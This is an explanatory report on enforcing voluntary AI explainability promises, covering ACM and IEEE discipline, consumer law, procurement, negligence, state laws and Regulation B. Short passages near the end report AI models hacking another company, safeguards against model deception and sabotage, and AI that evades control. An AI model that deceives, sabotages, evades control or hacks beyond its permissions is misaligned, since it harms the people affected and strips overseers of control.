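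An auditor could test the bank's refusal letters in perhaps a few days for an ordinary credit model, once the bank has given her access. Suppose 5% of the letters name a factor that played no part in the decision. If she picks 20 letters at random and checks each one properly against the model and its logs, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false letter (1 − 0.95^20). With 59 letters, the chance rises to 95%. Confirming only that each applicant received a letter would not show whether the stated reasons were true.

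## Can consortia and professional bodies punish a breach?

Suppose an auditor checks 59 of the bank's refusal letters and finds two that give false reasons. She can report the breach but cannot punish it. The engineer who set up the letters belongs to both ACM and IEEE, and the bank belongs to the Partnership on AI. ACM could expel the engineer, IEEE would probably decline to hear the complaint, and the Partnership has no published procedure for disciplining the bank.

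### A complaint to ACM

ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics handles alleged violations of the society's Code. Under the enforcement procedures that ACM had in August 2022, a complaint about the engineer could go through five steps:

1. The committee's chair decides whether to pursue it. It should normally arrive within 180 days of the violation and identify the part of the Code that the engineer broke.
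2. ACM may offer her a remedy, which ends the case if she accepts.
3. Otherwise, staff or committee members interview both sides and read the documents they supply. ACM tries to finish this stage within six months.
4. The chair, in consultation with ACM's chief executive, decides whether she violated the Code and recommends a penalty. The lightest is a letter of admonishment and the heaviest is expulsion.
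5. If she disputes the result, ACM's governing Council can hear the case. Three-quarters of all its members must agree that she probably broke the Code, and on the penalty.

She can then appeal. In 2022 appeals went to ACM's president, but ACM now has a separate committee for them.

The procedure covers only members, so ACM could discipline the engineer, or a manager who was also a member, but not the bank. ACM also has no power to demand the bank's model or logs, and without them it would struggle to show that a letter was false. The chair can turn away a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute, or if it is already the subject of legal action. Either could easily be true of a dispute over refused loans.

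The time limit is also a problem. An applicant who waits two years, applies again and only then suspects that her letter was false would need the chair's permission to complain. Even if she won, she could hardly use the result against the bank, because participants must keep the proceedings confidential. When the proceedings end, ACM tells participants to delete their copies of all related documents.

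### A complaint to IEEE

Anyone can file a complaint against an IEEE member under the society's bylaws. The complainant has five years from the misconduct, or from its discovery if nobody could reasonably have discovered it sooner (IEEE, 2022). This five-year limit suits hidden faults much better than a 180-day limit.

If IEEE's ethics committee takes the case forward, the president appoints a hearing board with the Board of Directors' agreement. Two-thirds of the hearing board must find against the engineer, and two-thirds of the directors must then confirm the finding and the sanction. The possible sanctions are an official reprimand, loss of a senior grade of membership, suspension and expulsion.

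IEEE's bylaws allow any of these penalties for a material violation of the Code of Ethics, but its instructions for submitting a report are much narrower. *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* requires a clear connection to IEEE's own policies, operations or interests, and warns that membership alone does not give IEEE jurisdiction. It also rules out matters involving members' employers. IEEE's FAQ adds that the reporting line accepts only reports about IEEE's business and activities.

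The auditor could reply that the Code of Ethics is itself an IEEE policy, and that the same list of things to report includes serious violations of it. But writing letters for a bank isn't an IEEE activity, so her report would probably fail at the first step. If IEEE did investigate, it wouldn't tell her the outcome.

### The cases that have become public

Few people complain to ACM about violations of the Code. In early 2023, Communications of the ACM reported 5 to 10 complaints a year, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM has about 100,000 members, so that is at most one complaint per 10,000 members each year. The rules on publications drew about 100 complaints a year.

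ACM's best-documented case concerns academic publishing. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in June 2021 the Council unanimously revoked the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering. He had leaked reviewers' names to a student and arranged for reviewers to post reviews that the student had written. ACM also banned him from publishing in its journals and proceedings until 2036. Reaching that decision took professional investigators and a joint committee with IEEE more than a year.

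IEEE also acted on complaints from members when it removed Min Wu as president of its Signal Processing Society over statements it judged harmful to another member's reputation. It barred her from leadership posts through 2027. A New York appeals court upheld the decision in December 2025 (FindLaw, *In re Min Wu v. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*).

Neither society appears to have published a case about an AI system's explanations. Both keep most proceedings confidential, so there may have been a case that outsiders don't know about, but a secret reprimand would not deter other engineers from writing false letters.

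### Why expulsion costs an engineer so little

Li's punishment was severe because professors need to publish and ACM runs many of the leading venues in computing. The bank's engineer doesn't need ACM for her work, and no country requires a general licence to build AI, so she could lose her membership and still produce the letters.

Lawyers have much more to lose, because in the United States each state's courts control who may practise law there and can disbar anyone who breaks the rules. These courts have already punished misuse of AI. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest waived if he completed probation. He had filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT invented, and then blamed an intern.

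State medical boards can likewise suspend or revoke a doctor's licence. The American Medical Association can't do this, and the American Bar Association can't disbar a lawyer. Both can expel members, who may then carry on working, so these associations have little more direct power over a career than ACM does. But unlike in computing, states can enforce their own rules for the profession, and their rules for lawyers largely follow the American Bar Association's model.

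A profession can have some of this power without a general licence, as actuaries do in the United States. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints and recommends penalties to the actuary's membership organisations, which can suspend or expel her. Insurance rules generally require a qualified member of a recognised actuarial body to sign the official opinion on an insurer's reserves, so an expelled actuary loses that work, though she could still forecast a bank's loan losses.

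A government could give ACM's penalties similar force by requiring a member in good standing to sign off on the explanations from any credit model. A member who approved a false explanation would then risk her livelihood. The government would have to make this rule because ACM cannot reserve work for its own members.

### Can the Partnership on AI expel a member?

Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says that the Board must approve every new partner and that companies that join make an annual charitable contribution. It mentions no way to complain about a partner, suspend one or expel one. The bylaws may give the Board such a power, but a bank has little reason to fear a power that the Partnership doesn't publicize. No partner appears to have been removed for ignoring a tenet.

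The Partnership relies on persuasion instead. Lyons, its first executive director, argued in VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power* that organisations would feel compelled to follow standards they had helped to set. This is plausible when a standard is specific. A bank that had argued for giving every refused applicant a true reason would be embarrassed to be caught giving false ones. The seventh tenet is too vague to have that effect. Lyons accepted that people might see the Partnership as a "fig leaf for industry".

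The digital-rights organisation Access Now tested this approach from the inside. It joined hoping, among other things, to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", as Access Now's *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* put it. About a year later, in October 2020, it resigned. The resignation letter from Access Now gave several reasons:

- Civil society had an increasingly small role in the Partnership.
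- Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes, or got them to consult civil society systematically.
- Members disagreed so widely that the Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now, which wanted firm limits on some technologies and an outright ban on others, including facial recognition for mass surveillance.

Lyons replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), she pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge. She also said that the Partnership's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies handled those issues internally, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition,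 she said the Partnership decided case by case where taking a position would have the most effect.

Access Now was one disappointed member among more than a hundred, and its dispute was mainly about surveillance. Still, Lyons's reply shows why outsiders find it so hard to judge whether persuasion works. If the Partnership improves a company's conduct but can't say which company, outsiders can't check the improvement or notice if it stops.

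The Partnership has set firmer terms for at least one project. According to Partnership on AI's *Annual report 24* (2025), organisations that supported its framework on AI-generated media had to produce case studies of how they applied it. The Partnership published 16, including ones from OpenAI, Meta and the BBC. It could require the same of lenders. A missing case study would at least be visible, even if the only penalty were removal from a list of supporters.

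### The chemical industry tried this first

Other industries have regulated themselves for longer. The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. To belong to the industry's trade association, companies had to promise to follow the programme's codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. For years the programme had no outside certification and no explicit sanctions for members that broke its codes.

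In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used plants' mandatory emissions reports to the government to compare members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part. The programme did not appear to speed up members' improvement, and they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

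Companies that join may differ from those that stay out in ways the researchers can't see, so the comparison doesn't prove that joining made any company worse. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) got a similar result with a different method. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

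The same two researchers found a very different result for safety. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%, so a programme without outside audits can work. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. False refusal letters are more like pollution, because they harm the applicant and the bank may never hear about it.

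The trade association later began to require outside certification. The best evidence that certification helps comes from another programme, the environmental management standard ISO 14001. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others did. They call the programme's sword "weak" because outside auditors check the management system, but nobody has to publish the findings.

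This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which works in much the same way, because it suggests that certifying a process can improve results even when the auditors don't test them. However, the facilities were also under the Clean Air Act, so a regulator was watching their emissions, while a certified bank might have nobody checking how many false letters it sends.

### Is AI too unlike medicine?

Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) argues that AI ethics has borrowed its principles from medicine without the conditions that make them work there. He identifies four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

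- **Common aims and duties to the people served.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer works for a company whose interests can conflict with those of users.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have had centuries to work out what good practice requires. AI developers come from many backgrounds and share no comparable tradition.
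- **Proven ways to turn principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees, professional boards and established procedures.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose her licence.

The refused loan fits the first point well because the engineer's client is the bank, and the applicant is a stranger whose interests may conflict with the bank's. The third point is somewhat weaker than it was in 2019. Developers now have IEEE 7001's levels and the ISO/IEC catalogue of methods, but they still lack a standard test of whether an explanation is true. The fourth point still holds for ACM and IEEE.

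Mittelstadt's contrast makes medicine look better than it is, since doctors can have financial reasons to overtreat and medical boards sometimes fail to stop dangerous doctors. But his argument requires only that medicine have ways of correcting doctors that the software industry lacks for engineers. One of his proposed remedies is to license developers of high-risk AI, which would give a disciplinary body a license it could revoke.

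Defenders of codes can reply that punishment was never the main purpose. A code can also shape how engineers think, damage the reputation of those who ignore it, and support those who object. These claims are partly testable, and the evidence for them is mixed.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider ACM's code when deciding, but this had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

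The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the 168 participants had split evenly, a yes-or-no question would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 21 percentage points. Combining answers from the 11 scenarios makes smaller differences easier to detect. The answers were also hypothetical, with no manager pressing for a deadline. More importantly, the experiment tested one exposure to a document, while medical students absorb their profession's norms over years of supervised work. The result is strong evidence against emailing engineers a code and expecting them to change, but much weaker evidence about teaching ethics throughout a degree. IEEE can influence that teaching because it helps to fund ABET, which accredits many engineering and computing courses.

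Damage to reputation can only work as a penalty if people learn about the breach. ACM consulted until April 2023 on a draft policy that would have let it tell an offender's employer about more serious violations. That would make expulsion a harsher penalty for the engineer, unless her employer had wanted the false letters. ACM's lawyers warned that the draft carried a significant risk of defamation claims.

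Support for employees who object has the best precedent. In the early 1970s, three engineers lost their jobs at BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, after warning that its automatic train control was unsafe. IEEE filed a brief in their lawsuit arguing that engineers have a professional duty to protect the public, and the case ended in a settlement. IEEE's bylaws still allow it to support people whose livelihoods are at risk because they followed its Code, including by publishing findings in their favour or joining a court case.

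An engineer who refused to produce the bank's false letters could ask for that help, but she might not know it exists. The reporting line's FAQ advises members who want help dealing with their employers to hire their own lawyer or consult the employer.

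## When does a voluntary promise bind in law?

ACM could expel the engineer who set up the false letters, but the Partnership on AI would probably do nothing to the bank. Courts and regulators can sometimes hold the bank to its promise if the bank used it to attract customers, put it in a contract, or is subject to a law that gives it force.

### Misleading consumers in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005) bans unfair practices by businesses towards consumers. It is still in force, and member states apply it through their own laws, courts and consumer authorities. Under Article 6(2)(b), a business misleads consumers by breaking a code of conduct if all of these are true:

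- It has undertaken to be bound by the code.
- It tells consumers so, for example in an advertisement.
- The commitment it broke is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified".
- The breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that she would not otherwise have taken.

Suppose the bank advertises its loans with the words "Proud member of the Partnership on AI" and then sends false refusal letters. It has not broken a firm commitment, because the seventh tenet only states what members believe. The tenets may not be a code of conduct either. The European Union defines one as an agreement or set of rules that defines how businesses will behave if they undertake to be bound by it, and the seventh tenet does not specify any behaviour. Nor has the bank broken a firm commitment under the ACM statement, because it never undertook to follow the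 statement and ACM only "encouraged" explanations.

The result is different if the bank advertises that every refusal comes with its true reasons. That promise is firm, and an auditor with the model and its logs can verify it. The bank might object that its own slogan is not a code of conduct. Chiari (2017) notes, in the context of corporate social responsibility, that companies promote codes they wrote themselves as well as ones they signed, but a single sentence is hardly a set of rules. The objection probably wouldn't protect the bank, because Article 6(1) separately bans false information likely to affect consumers' decisions. An applicant who chose this bank over a rival because of the slogan would have a good case.

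The European Union treats some claims as unfair whatever their effect, including falsely claiming to have signed a code and displaying a quality mark without authorisation. A bank that displayed IEEE's certification mark without having the certificate would therefore be in breach immediately. But this protects the applicant very little, because a bank can truthfully say that it belongs to the Partnership and still give her a false reason.

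Pavillon, a legal scholar, examines how codes of conduct and the directive influence each other. Article 6(2)(b) is likely to have an unwelcome influence on the codes, because an industry body can protect its members by writing "we aim to explain" instead of "we will explain", and the members can still advertise that they belong.

### Deceiving consumers in the United States

American federal law has no special rule about codes of conduct. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in general, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition agency, enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

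The table applies the European and American tests to three advertisements for loans. In each case the bank has been sending false letters.

| What the bank advertises | EU, Article 6(2)(b) | US, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to the Partnership on AI, whose members believe that people should be able to understand AI | Not a breach, because a belief is not a firm commitment | Probably not deceptive, if the bank is a member |
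| It supports ACM's principles, which encourage explanations | Not a breach, because encouragement is not a commitment | Deceptive if customers would reasonably conclude that the bank explains its refusals truthfully |
| Every refusal comes with its true reasons | A breach if the promise counts as a code; if not, Article 6(1) probably applies | Deceptive |

The main difference, shown in the second row, is that Article 6(2)(b) depends on the wording of the code, whereas the American test depends on what customers understand from the advertisement as a whole. If the bank wrote "We follow ACM's principles on explaining decisions", customers would expect explanations, since few would look up the principles and find the word "encouraged". So a weak principle can support a deception case if a company presents it as a strong one.

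The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A bank that advertised that its letters give true reasons, but had never tested them against its model, would be at fault even if nobody had yet found a false letter. This makes enforcement considerably easier, because the FTC can ask to see the test. The 95% agreement between the bank's imitation model and the real one would not be an adequate test of the reasons.

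The law has three large gaps from the applicant's point of view:

- The FTC Act excludes banks. The FTC could pursue an online lender that isn't a bank, or the software firm that sold the bank its explanation tool, but the bank itself answers to banking regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which apply a similar test for deception.
- Consumers can't sue under section 5, so she depends on the agency to take an interest.
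- The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order, and the company faces fines of more than $50,000 per violation if it breaks the order.

### Cases the FTC has brought

The FTC has acted against several companies over claims about what their AI products can do. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general text, and in 2025 it ordered Workado to stop making claims it could not support. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after calling its service "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC also said IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim that its facial-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

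In each of these cases, the company had made a claim specific enough to test and had not tested it adequately. None of the claims was about explanations, but a software firm that advertises a tool giving "the real reason for every decision" has made the same kind of claim, and it could fail in the same way. The phrase "explainable AI" may be too vague to test, and a firm that advertises it can at least argue about what it meant, because the frameworks define it in many ways.

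The closest precedent for an industry code is from online advertising. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over claims about tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry consortium. The code required members to disclose how they collected and used data. The FTC could seek a penalty because a 2011 order already barred Google from misrepresenting its compliance with such programmes. The case shows that a consortium's code can have legal consequences even if the consortium never punishes anyone, provided the code requires something definite.

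In 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, two developers of the most advanced models, for information about potential consumer-protection violations. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation began that summer. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the subpoenas, which seek documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and also covers marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relays Curi's account.

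The marketing materials could matter most for voluntary promises. A security failure is not deceptive in itself, but it can show that an earlier claim about security was false. The FTC could examine claims about explanations in the same way, by comparing what a company told customers about its model's reasoning with what its researchers knew. Nothing reported so far suggests that it is doing this, and an investigation may end without a case.

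States also have their own deception laws. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deception law, asking the court to stop the challenged practices and hold Altman personally liable. Many state laws also let consumers sue, which can help people whom the FTC overlooks.

### Contracts and public procurement

A promise in a contract binds whoever signed it, even if the promise comes from a voluntary standard. The bank could require its software supplier to reach level 3 for users under IEEE 7001 and to prove that the reasons given are true. If the supplier delivered an imitation model, the bank could claim damages or end the contract. The contract could also specify what the standards leave open, such as the explanation method, the comparison applicant and the share of letters the parties will test.

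The Public Buyers Community, a European network of public purchasers supported by the European Commission, publishes model clauses that public bodies can use when buying AI. They grew out of clauses written by the City of Amsterdam. Under the 2023 edition for high-risk systems, the supplier must, on request, help the public body explain to an affected person how the system reached a particular outcome. The help must at least identify the key factors behind the result and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one.

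This clause is more demanding than almost anything in the consortia's principles. It binds a named party and requires real causes and a counterfactual, which the public body can check by resubmitting the case with the change. If a city used such a system to refuse housing benefit, it could tell the resident that her declared savings were the key factor, and that savings 2,000 euros lower would have changed the result. The clause does not specify how to rank factors, so a supplier could still choose a method that leaves out a factor it does not want to mention.

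The clauses are optional, and normally only the city can enforce them. The resident has not signed the contract, and courts let outsiders rely on a contract only in limited circumstances, typically when the parties intended to give them rights. The refused loan applicant is likewise an outsider to the contract between the bank and its supplier. She may not have a contract with the bank either, since it turned her down before they made one. A city has some reason to insist on true explanations, because residents vote and can appeal, but a bank that saves money by sending cheap letters may prefer not to question its supplier.

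### Negligence

Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue for negligence even without a promise or contract. She generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her a loss that the law compensates. In these cases, courts often accept voluntary codes as evidence of what reasonable care involves, though they don't treat them as law.

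A voluntary code is only evidence of what reasonable care requires, whether the claimant or the defendant cites it. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs without working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because an entire industry can fall behind what reasonable care requires. By the same reasoning, a software firm can't defend an unsafe opaque system simply by showing that its competitors' systems are opaque too. Conversely, the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers state that breaking a rule does not automatically give anyone a right to sue, although it may be evidence that a lawyer fell below the proper standard.

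Following a recognised framework should therefore help a defendant, but it does not guarantee success. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) advises that organisations adopting NIST's practices for generative AI "may be able to rely on them" against future negligence claims. The firm is right to be cautious, because NIST wrote the practices as suggestions and a court could still decide that a careful company would have done more.

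A patient could probably make better use of professional documents than the loan applicant could. Suppose a doctor follows an opaque tool's advice to stop a patient's medication, and the patient has a stroke. Her lawyer could cite the American Medical Association's 2025 policy, under which explainable tools should be the norm and exceptions should be rare and justified. The doctor could reply that the policy guides the association's lobbying, and that what matters is how competent doctors practise. A court would hear experts on both sides, and the policy would be one piece of evidence among several.

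The applicant faces two obstacles that the patient doesn't. The first is that her loss is purely financial, and courts in both the United States and England are reluctant to compensate such losses in negligence. The second arises if she sues the engineer, because American courts have mostly declined to hold programmers to a professional standard as they do doctors. In 1979, for example, a federal court in New Jersey refused to recognise a new claim for "computer malpractice". The ACM Code's ban on false claims would be useful evidence of what a careful engineer does, but only if a court agreed to consider that question.

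### European standards and the code for general-purpose models

Legislators can also give voluntary texts legal effect. The EU often does this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its product meets those requirements.

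The AI Act uses this approach for high-risk AI, which includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, so a harmonised standard could cover explainability, at least for the loan officer. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In December 2026 a lender therefore gains no practical protection from the presumption. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create that presumption, and IEEE 7001 could do so only if a European standards body adopted it and the Commission cited it.

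If the drafters followed TS 6254 and defined explanations to include justifications, a developer might be presumed to satisfy the law by giving reasons that had no influence on the decision. An authority could still challenge the presumption, but it would have to show why conformity was not enough.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for such models, which have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is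 for breaching the Act, so it can also apply to providers who haven't signed the code.

The code does very little to help explain a model's decisions. Under its transparency chapter, providers that sign the code agree to document a model's design, training process and data, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limitations. The safety chapter mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. If the bank's supplier built its loan-reading tool on a signatory's model, the supplier would receive a description of the model but no way to find out why it recommended refusing a particular loan.

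### American states that reward a framework

Some American states have tried to encourage companies to follow NIST or ISO frameworks by giving legal protection to those that do. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids, among other things, developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risks.

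The relevant chapter contains no duty to explain decisions, so the Texas defence can't excuse a false letter as such. The defence might still encourage companies to work on explanations, because the NIST profile covers them. One of the profile's suggested actions (*MS-2.9-001*, as copied at myctrl.tools) is to apply explanation methods, such as counterfactual prompts and "surrogate models", and document the results. But the imitation model behind the bank's false letters is a surrogate model, so the bank could document it and cite that record as evidence that it followed NIST. The bank could also skip this action and still argue that it had substantially complied, since the profile has about 200 others.

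In Texas, a company can escape liability without the framework. It has the same defence if it discovers the violation through testing or through feedback from anyone who believes a violation has occurred. Only the attorney general can bring a case, apart from some follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies, and must give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Because companies have these other ways to avoid liability, the benefit of adopting a framework seems small.

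Colorado had planned a similar reward in its 2024 AI Act, which would have protected companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but that Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced it with a law that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and, according to the National Law Review, no longer includes the protection. The new law requires companies to describe adverse decisions to the people affected, and makes a violation a deceptive trade practice whether or not the company had promised anything. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June 2026 that enforcement was on hold because of a lawsuit by xAI.

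Dropping the protection was probably good for applicants, since neither framework ensures that a company's letters are true.

### When the law enforces a company's own framework

California has gone furthest in turning voluntary promises into legal duties. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies its strictest rules to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that evades control.

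The company writes its own framework, but California requires it to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, and incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, although a company that broke its framework repeatedly could owe much more.

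*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

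SB 53 places no explicit duty of explainability or interpretability on developers, but a developer could create one through its own framework. Suppose a developer adopted the Partnership on AI's checklist in its framework and promised to test the interpretability of every model that might help to build a weapon. If it released such a model without the test, it would violate its framework, and a financial penalty would back the Partnership's baseline practice for the first time. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might violate this ban if it examined 30% of a model's computation and announced that the model contained no circuit for deception, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

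SB 53 does not help the refused applicant. A refused loan is not a catastrophe, so even a written promise to explain refusals would fall outside the kind of framework the law enforces. The law can also fail to cover much more serious events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that it did not apply when OpenAI's models hacked another company. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law a year earlier, now wanted California to strengthen it. One expert suggested that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

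An early dispute shows how a company can defend itself even when its promise is legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required such models to have special safeguards against behaviour like deception and sabotage. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

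OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. Nolan reports that OpenAI also conceded it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

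OpenAI had written the safeguard into its own document, yet the two sides still disagreed about whether it applied. A promise to make a model "interpretable" would leave far more room for disagreement. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that regretted including an interpretability test in its framework could remove it at any time, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

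## What happens when the law itself requires an explanation?

California enforces promises that AI developers wrote for themselves, whereas US federal law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The European Union gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and its AI Act contains another right to an explanation for decisions based on high-risk systems.

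### What an American lender must write

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out how lenders must comply. Its section on notices, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can get them by asking within 60 days.

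The lender has to disclose its principal reasons, and they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It can't merely cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Suppose the bank is American and its model refused the applicant mainly because of her income. A compliant notice could be very short:

> We have refused your application for a loan of $10,000. Principal reason: income insufficient for amount of credit requested.

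The bank would add its name and address, a standard paragraph on discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that supervises it. This notice would not comply:

> We have refused your application for a loan of $10,000. You did not reach the score we require. You also have limited credit experience.

The second sentence gives a reason that Regulation B expressly calls insufficient. The third is specific but false, since the model gave almost no weight to her credit history. The bank could have taken the phrase "limited credit experience" from the sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which lists 23 common reasons and leaves space for others. That would be no defence, because a lender that ticks the closest reason on the list breaks the rule if its system used a different one.

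Regulation B therefore prohibits the justifications that ISO/IEC TS 6254 allows. When a system automatically refuses people because of one factor, the lender must disclose that factor. The second bank's system stopped at the income check, so the bank could not cite her credit history instead.

In other ways the rule requires little. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The bank doesn't have to reveal the 31% estimate, the 20% cut-off or the income that would have qualified the applicant for the loan.

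Lenders also have some choice over which reasons to call principal. For systems that award points, the CFPB accepts two methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other compares them with the average among all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest short are the reasons. Suppose a third lender has a pass mark of 60:

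| | Income | Credit history | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 25 | 17 | 18 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 26 | 35 | 24 | 85 |

Under the first method, she is 15 points short on income and 2 on credit history, so income is clearly the main reason. Under the second, she is 16 points short on income and 20 on credit history, so credit history comes first. The lender may use either method, or another that produces results substantially similar to either.

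The bank still has much less freedom than when it explains a decision voluntarily, because it can't hide an awkward factor by picking a convenient comparison applicant. But both methods need separate points for each factor. A deep neural network doesn't assign them, so the bank would first have to estimate each factor's influence with a post hoc method, and different post hoc methods can give conflicting estimates.

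### What the regulator said about complex models, and withdrew

In a circular printed in the Federal Register (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote added that because post hoc explanations only approximate the model, lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

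The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added the example of an algorithm that refuses someone credit because of her profession. A notice that cites "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender treats her profession as a sign of future income.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with many other documents, on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

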